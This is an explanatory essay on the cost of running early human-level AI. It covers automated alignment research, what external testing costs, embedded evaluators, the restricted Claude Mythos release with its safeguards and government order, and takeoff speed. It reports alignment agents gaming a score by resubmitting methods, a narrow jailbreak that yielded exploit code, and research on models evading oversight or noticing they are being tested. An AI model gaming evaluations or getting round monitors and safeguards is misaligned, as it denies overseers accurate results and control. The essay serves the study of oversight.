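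The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

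In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test measured only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, a ratio of about 0.03, so this work didn't need an expensive human-level system. Even if each copy cost $20,000 per eight-hour day, running five copies for 48 hours would cost $600,000. That is a tiny part of a leading developer's budget, so the price would hardly stop a developer from doing research like this during an expensive period.

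Research without a good measure of success is the harder problem. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Many of these, such as hallucination and jailbreaks, annoy or endanger customers, so competing developers have commercial reasons to fix them anyway. Developers are more likely to put cost reduction ahead of work on failures that are rare or appear only after days of independent work. The agents would also have nothing to optimise until someone found a way to measure those failures.

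The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research could go wrong even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then believe that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Looking for such errors takes people and copies of the AI away from building that model, so a developer in a close race has a reason to stop looking early.

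## Whether outsiders can test and study a model that costs this much

Outside testers have no rival to beat, so they could keep looking for errors after a developer in a close race has stopped. But they need money to run an expensive model and the developer's permission to use it.

Price is a bigger obstacle for safety testers than for customers. A customer pays for a piece of work once. Showing that a model can do something may also take just one good run, which is why Ord's session at the United Nations would be affordable. But a tester who wants to know how often the model fails, or to be fairly sure that it doesn't do something dangerous, has to pay for similar work hundreds or thousands of times.

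### How many runs a test takes

Suppose a model succeeds at a kind of task with probability p. If a tester runs it n times, the measured success rate will typically be off by about

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which statisticians call the standard error. When p is near one half, 100 runs give a standard error of five percentage points. They cost $300 at $3 a run and $300,000 at $3,000 a run. The result is still rough, since a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

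Looking for rare behaviour takes many more runs. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. A tester needs about 3 ÷ q runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 3,000 runs if it occurs once in 1,000. The last column of the table uses the $20,000-a-day system and counts a day's work as one run.

| What the tester wants | Runs | At $3 a run | At $3,000 a run | At $20,000 a run |
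|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate near one half, standard error of 5 points | 100 | $300 | $300,000 | $2 million |
| The same, standard error of 1 point | 2,500 | $7,500 | $7.5 million | $50 million |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100 behaviour | 300 | $900 | $900,000 | $6 million |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | 3,000 | $9,000 | $9 million | $60 million |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | 30,000 | $90,000 | $90 million | $600 million |

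A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a developer running 10,000 copies, each on a day-long task, could still get almost ten failures on the first day.

Testers need fewer runs if they know what they are looking for. If putting the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave raises the rate of misbehaviour from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, they need only about 60 runs, or $180,000 at $3,000 a run. They can also restart the model many times from just before a crucial decision, without rerunning the whole task. Neither method shows how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use or helps much with failures that nobody has thought of. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has released optstop, an open-source tool that helps testers use compute where it is most useful.

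### What evaluations cost now

Most current evaluations cost far less than the amounts on the right-hand side of the table. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led by researchers at Princeton University, ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The physics study by Chandra and colleagues cost $800 for all five agents.

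AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Fifty million output tokens would cost far more than that, so many runs probably stopped early, and most of the tokens were probably text the model reread at a lower price. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 a run. At $10 a run, a tester could look for a 1-in-1,000 behaviour with 3,000 runs for $30,000, which a university group might afford.

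Running a model costs more as it takes on longer tasks, even if it stays cheap compared with people. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take, using AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. When a task would take a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour of human work and can use billions on a week of it.

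At the highest rate AISI paid, $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion-token run would cost $1,200. The AI would still be much cheaper than the engineer, who earns $4,000 in a five-day week, but 3,000 such runs would cost $3.6 million. Testing could therefore become too expensive for most outside groups before an expensive period, or even without one.

Some tests already cost so much that repeating them is hard to justify. METR's agents in the NanoGPT contest spent about $10,000 each, so 100 runs would cost $1 million. *FrontierMath Erdős* spent almost $20,000 on failed attempts with only one attempt per problem, and one attempt is weak evidence of how reliably a model would solve that problem.

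A leading developer could pay any of these bills. Looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would cost $9 million at $3,000 a run, which is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Nonprofit evaluators and university groups would find such bills much harder to pay.

### Ability that a small budget hides

A tester could save money by giving the model fewer tokens per run, but this can make the model look much less capable than it is. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A government that relied on the first result would badly underestimate what a user with the larger budget could do.

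Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing on the small budget also understated progress. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If it doubled every five months on the small budget, it would double about every three months on the large one.

AISI chose its low limit not only to save money but also because, it explains, models without the limit succeed at so many of the tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. It also notes that performance on its cyber range, a simulated network for testing longer attacks, would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

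More spending doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. METR found that a larger token budget can lengthen a model's time horizon on software tasks, but only to a limited extent when the model works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings apply to all software work. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy more often than not.

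*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may also seem to gain nothing from more compute because the test's rules don't let it use the compute well. The paper recommends that evaluators report ability at a range of compute budgets and describe the rules they used. A developer could then see whether a model had reached its limit or had run out of tokens.

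The best hope for testing an expensive system is to predict its results at large budgets from its results at small ones. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If that pattern held, a tester could run the model at a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the full budget, then estimate the success rate at the full budget. Together, the four runs would cost less than one full run.

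Some tasks show no sign of success until the token budget is large. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and had no trend to extrapolate. AISI also found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. The abilities that appear only at large budgets may include the most dangerous ones, so someone has to pay for at least a few runs at the budget that a rich company or a government would use.

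### What outsiders can do with open-weight models

Researchers can run an open-weight model as often as they can afford, inspect its parameters and retrain it, all without asking its developer. Eight H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter and handle many runs at once. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip costs less than $400 a day.

The best open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in 2025, and in late 2026 it is still some months. But such comparisons usually count from the day a developer releases a model. If a developer kept its system in-house for six months, as Gwern would expect, open-weight models might be nine months or more behind the best existing system.

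Outsiders could partly make up for this by running an open-weight model for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Researchers could use very long reasoning and many parallel attempts to build a small version of the expensive system, and study how such systems go wrong before a leading developer releases one. At 25 times $400 a day, this would cost about $10,000 a day.

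Giving weaker models more inference compute could not fully reproduce the leading system. Performance levelled off in every period the analysis covered, and models with more training did better at any inference budget. Larger models also got more out of each token on harder and longer tasks, where an expensive human-level system would stand out.

Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones, as in Chen and colleagues' study, but others do so less well, as Anthropic found when it had weak models supervise stronger ones. Research on open-weight models can show which dangers to look for and which methods might help, but someone still has to test the human-level model itself.

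### Who could pay for the runs

Developers already give some testers free access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it uses free tokens from these companies for evaluations, research and engineering.

While the model is expensive to run, giving testers free tokens would take up chips that the developer could use for something else. Looking for a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 day-long tasks would take 3,000 copy-days. A developer with 10,000 copies could provide that by lending testers 100 of them for a month. At $20,000 per copy per day, the loan would be worth $60 million, which is a large gift to a nonprofit but a small part of what the developer spends on running the system.

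Governments could provide computing power instead, but little compared with what the system needs. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips that are broadly comparable to H100s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $260,000 a day to rent, so the machine could run only about 13 copies at a time of a system that uses $20,000 of chip time a day. The 3,000 day-long runs would take nearly eight months.

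Isambard-AI would be much more useful for open-weight models, since it could run hundreds of copies of the eight-chip model. To run a closed system there, the government would first need the developer to give it the weights. A government could instead pay the developer to run the tests on the developer's own chips, but the developer would still have to agree.

### What only the developer can allow

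Money and permission limit different kinds of work.

| Work | What money limits | What permission limits |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring ability | Number of runs and tokens per run | Whether testers can use the model, and with which safeguards switched on |
| Finding rare failures | Thousands of new runs | Access to records of the developer's own runs |
| Studying the model's internals | Chips and researchers' time | Access to the weights |
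| Checking claims about training | Mainly staff time | Access to internal data and employees |

The second row suggests that testers could get around the sampling problem without paying for new runs if they can read the records of the developer's own use. A developer with 10,000 copies at work produces 10,000 copy-days of records every day, more than three times as many as the 1-in-1,000 test needs. Testers could use a cheap model to search these records for suspicious behaviour and examine the worst cases themselves. The records cover only the work that the developer assigned, but that is also the work most likely to cause trouble while the system stays in-house.

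Outsiders have rarely had that sort of access. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, laboratory work and avoiding oversight, among other abilities. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late. A model can cause harm while only its developer is using it, and the danger depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover all of its work. Models may also notice that someone is testing them. The Hugging Face break-in happened well before the stage that outsiders usually test.

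Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by working inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people, whose access to Anthropic's internal tools is almost the same as that of the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

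Anthropic says it can't publish all of the evidence, because some would help malicious users and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to know almost as much about its systems as it does and to tell the public what they conclude.

OpenAI chose narrower projects. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

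Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that a model is trying to undermine its own training or control, or those of its successors, and will study whether anyone could detect this from its reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project to check how well the company's own alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

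OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the projects and the choice of assessors but argues that the projects don't fulfil that promise. Their fixed scope could matter while human-level AI is expensive, because a team with six weeks to review one set of tests might never see the data that the model was producing to train a cheaper successor.

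### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early trial of deep access. It began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like arrangement, and ran until October 29. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

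METR had scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The price of running them therefore had little effect on the assessment. A team of this size could assess a system that costs $20,000 a day in the same way, as long as records and interviews can answer the question. The team couldn't use this method to learn what the system would do in a dangerous situation that hadn't yet come up.

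In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had access to, was less certain. It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the measures in that version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR differed somewhat on how close they were to the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and thought they might already have crossed it. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

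Readers can't check most of it, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same commercial reasons.

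The published evidence leaves room for disagreement. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's overall judgement that progress was about twice as fast relied partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, and some members of its team disagreed.

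The researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this kind of arrangement in September. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden, because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Auditors in other fields use established methods to check specific claims, but AI companies rarely make claims specific enough to check. An embedded evaluator therefore often has to offer an expert opinion instead, which other experts could test only if they saw the evidence.

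In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to be trusted with this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The right to report redactions partly addresses this criticism, because the public would at least learn that Anthropic had withheld something, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

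A more expensive model would make this dependence worse. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. If the company stops supplying free tokens, an evaluator can pay for $300 of runs itself but probably not $9 million, so the company could end the more expensive tests without formally withdrawing permission. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources. A developer could protect evaluators by committing a fixed amount of compute before testing begins and letting them decide how to use it.

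## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic set aside compute for outsiders, offering selected organisations up to $100 million of free use of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was too good at hacking to release to everyone. The credits were for finding flaws in the organisations' software, not for evaluating the model. But for nine weeks Anthropic had a model well ahead of those on public sale, charged a high price for it and let few people use it. This is the closest real case to the expensive start that Ord describes.

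### From a leak to a public release

The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview in March, when Fortune reported its existence after an accidental data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic announced the model on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

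Quartz (2026) reports that a small group of users accessed the model without permission on the first day of its restricted release. Anthropic investigated and found that the breach hadn't spread beyond an outside vendor's systems.

On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later it released two versions of an updated model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to vetted partners.

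Three days after that, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

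Two updates followed. The price stayed the same in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the lower price of the November versions.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later up to 200 | $25 / $125 |
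| June 9 | Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 / $50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | $10 / $50 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Anyone | $10 / $50 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 / $40 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 / $40 |

### A high price, but below a wage

Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it probably didn't cost more than a person. If a day of the engineer's work takes 5 million output tokens, as in the earlier example, the model would have cost $625 for the day, compared with the engineer's wage of $800. At Fable 5's price, the same work costs $250. The token count is illustrative, and Mythos Preview couldn't have done the engineer's whole job, since even later versions failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

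Mythos Preview differed from an expensive human-level system in why it had few users. Anthropic chose who could use it, while a system with a cost ratio of 25 would have few users even without restrictions. Many others wanted Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes major companies and governments "clamoring" for access to models of this kind.

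The price also had much less far to fall than that of the $20,000-a-day system. Anthropic cut it by 60% in nine weeks, which would take about seven months at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for open-weight models. The same cut would bring the $20,000-a-day system down only to $8,000, still ten times the engineer's wage. After June the price fell much more slowly. Over the seven months to November it dropped by a factor of about three, or roughly sevenfold a year, while the model improved. Some of the drop could reflect a lower profit margin, but Anthropic does not publish its costs.

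### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software, and developing an exploit, meaning code or input that takes advantage of the weakness.

The jump in exploit capability was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

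In mid-May, Axios reported outside tests suggesting that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI thinks similar claims about the ordinary GPT-5.5 arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Compared with their 2025 level, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April and 262% more in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

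Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The second advantage is doubtful, because Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

### Danger or cost

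Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Draft text in the March leak reportedly also described the model as expensive to serve, and some critics concluded that cost was the real reason. The report of the draft's wording is secondhand, but the model's price, five times that of Opus 4.8, also suggests that it is expensive to serve.

Others suspected that Anthropic restricted the release partly for publicity. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described the announcement as having elements of a stunt and compared it to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he didn't address its lead in writing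 exploits.

The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation came after the public release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, yet Anthropic sold one to anybody and the other only to vetted partners. It did the same with version 5.2 in November. The cost of serving the model can't explain the difference in access. A seller with high costs can also normally charge more instead of limiting sales to approved customers.

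But cost could still explain why the public waited until June. Anthropic was short of computing power in April, and a model that needed several times as much per token would have made the shortage worse. One commenter in an online discussion expected new chips to bring the cost down to about twice that of Opus by the end of 2026. Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Opus 4.8. The safeguards and the lower price arrived on the same day, so the release date fits either explanation.

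Anthropic's statements don't make clear why it released Fable 5 when it did. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on June 2, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch and outsiders had been attacking them for weeks. An Anthropic product manager told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in the safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to have its best model on sale, as it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

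Competition may also have been a motive. *Behold Mythos!*, from the same newsletter, describes how Fable 5 also refused or handed over requests that looked like attempts at distillation. At launch it gave people building advanced AI worse answers without telling them. Anthropic made this limit visible after an outcry. A developer worried about rivals copying its model would want to keep it among trusted partners even if the model were cheap and harmless.

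Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addresses the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. It argues that the company's actions are understandable on economic grounds, and that the cynicism is fed by how Anthropic justifies them. That seems fair. Danger explains why Mythos is still restricted, and cost may well have influenced when the public got Fable. Outsiders can't tell how much cost mattered without knowing how much computing power the model used, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed even its size.

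### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Fixing them was much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by May 22 Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and they had patched 97. One patch fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic says the flaw could have let an attacker forge a certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine.

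In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. The table uses the breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Status on November 2 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
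| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet in the ledger | 30,617 |
| Total | 37,966 |

The 217 is a minimum. Anthropic rarely updates the ledger, and in September its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Those fixes could be most of what Glasswing achieved, but outsiders can't count them.

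VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could also mean that the programme worked, if maintainers fixed the flaws before anyone used them.

Too few people were available to check and fix software flaws. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which shifted the checking to volunteers. The lead maintainer of curl received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down in the spring, according to Resilient Cyber.

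Cheaper tokens or more copies would only have lengthened that queue. Anthropic put up to $100 million into model use and $4 million into donations to open-source security groups, and in hindsight the defenders could have used more donations. The delay was also dangerous, since serious flaws reported through the project took two weeks on average to patch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

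Toner's adaptation buffer therefore helped less than it might have. Most of the known flaws in open-source software were still unfixed when Fable 5 went on sale, so the public's protection depended on the safeguards.

### What the safeguards did, and the government's order

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check both requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers usually gets only harmless requests through. In early data, at least 95% of sessions never handed anything to the weaker model. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

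Amazon researchers soon found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and issued its order on June 12. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

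When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new safeguards block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but they also block ordinary programming requests more often.

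The dispute left the government with more access than it had before. Anthropic promised to give it early use of important new models, staff to work beside its testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The compute would matter most for a model that officials couldn't afford to run. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Within three months, then, officials were requesting the kind of restricted release that Anthropic had chosen for itself.

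### How long it lasted and who ended it

The public waited nine weeks for the model's general abilities, or about twelve counting the interruption. The restriction on its hacking abilities was still in place in late 2026, though Anthropic had loosened it. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the company merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers in October, and security teams can now apply for access to advanced hacking abilities on several models.

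Anthropic could end the restriction in stages because classifiers can distinguish a request to break into a network from a request to tidy up a spreadsheet. A high running cost limits harmless and dangerous work alike, and when the cost falls, both become easier to do unless the developer has safeguards ready by then.

One company's restriction can keep an ability scarce only until competitors catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead. Anthropic's own next models improved faster. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. By November Opus 5.5, from what had been the cheaper line in June, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The tasks may have changed between the two results, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a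 large gap.

Anthropic decided who got the model in April and when to release it to everyone else, in June. Within three days of the June release, the US government used export controls to overrule it, and the government then decided when the model could return. The order applied to access by foreign nationals and didn't forbid Anthropic's American staff to keep improving the model. A government that used the same power on an expensive human-level system could keep it off the market while its developer continued to make it cheaper. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

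## What an expensive start implies for the speed of takeoff

A developer that can't sell an expensive system at a profit, or that a government has barred from selling it, can still use it for AI research. AI could then move far beyond human level while most people had barely seen the first human-level system. The speed of this advance depends partly on how many copies the developer can run. Two researchers worked out the basic reasoning in 2010.

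### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a then-popular forecast that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within about 20 years. They questioned the second step. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. New ideas may arrive slowly however many people look for them, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Sandberg thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 working for ten.

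If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing power. The first system uses nearly all of it, so they can't run many more copies until they get more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, one human-level AI needs only a small part of the existing hardware, which is called a hardware overhang. The developer can immediately run many copies, or fewer copies that are faster or larger, and takeoff can be sudden.

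Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be softer than a late one. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. People would also be unprepared for a late breakthrough, because few institutions would maintain expensive precautions through decades of disappointing results.

An expensive first human-level AI resembles the hardware-limited case described in 2010, but a "soft" takeoff would now be faster than expected then. Sandberg expected growth to begin at the pace of Moore's law, doubling roughly every two years, so 10,000 copies would become 20,000 in that time. If a developer's computing capacity instead grew fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, 10,000 copies would become 160,000 in the same time, even if each copy needed as much compute as before.

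### When training takes far more compute than running

The 2010 argument assumes that a project that can barely afford to build a human-level AI can also barely afford to run it. This isn't true of today's language models. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom does a calculation similar to Davidson's for GPT-4 and finds that the roughly 24,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3 could run 1.2 million copies of its 70-billion-parameter version.

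A developer could be short of hardware until the last day of training and have a large hardware overhang the next day. Hardware scarcity makes takeoff gradual only if the finished system is also expensive to run. Devrandom allows that a developer might reach human level sooner by combining many weaker models, which would need more hardware per copy and so reduce the overhang.

Some readers also doubted that a million copies would together be much smarter than one. Identical copies might have the same blind spots, and large human organisations get more done than an individual without being much more intelligent. One reply was that copies can share what they learn far more easily than people can, because the developer can train one model on new material and update all the others.

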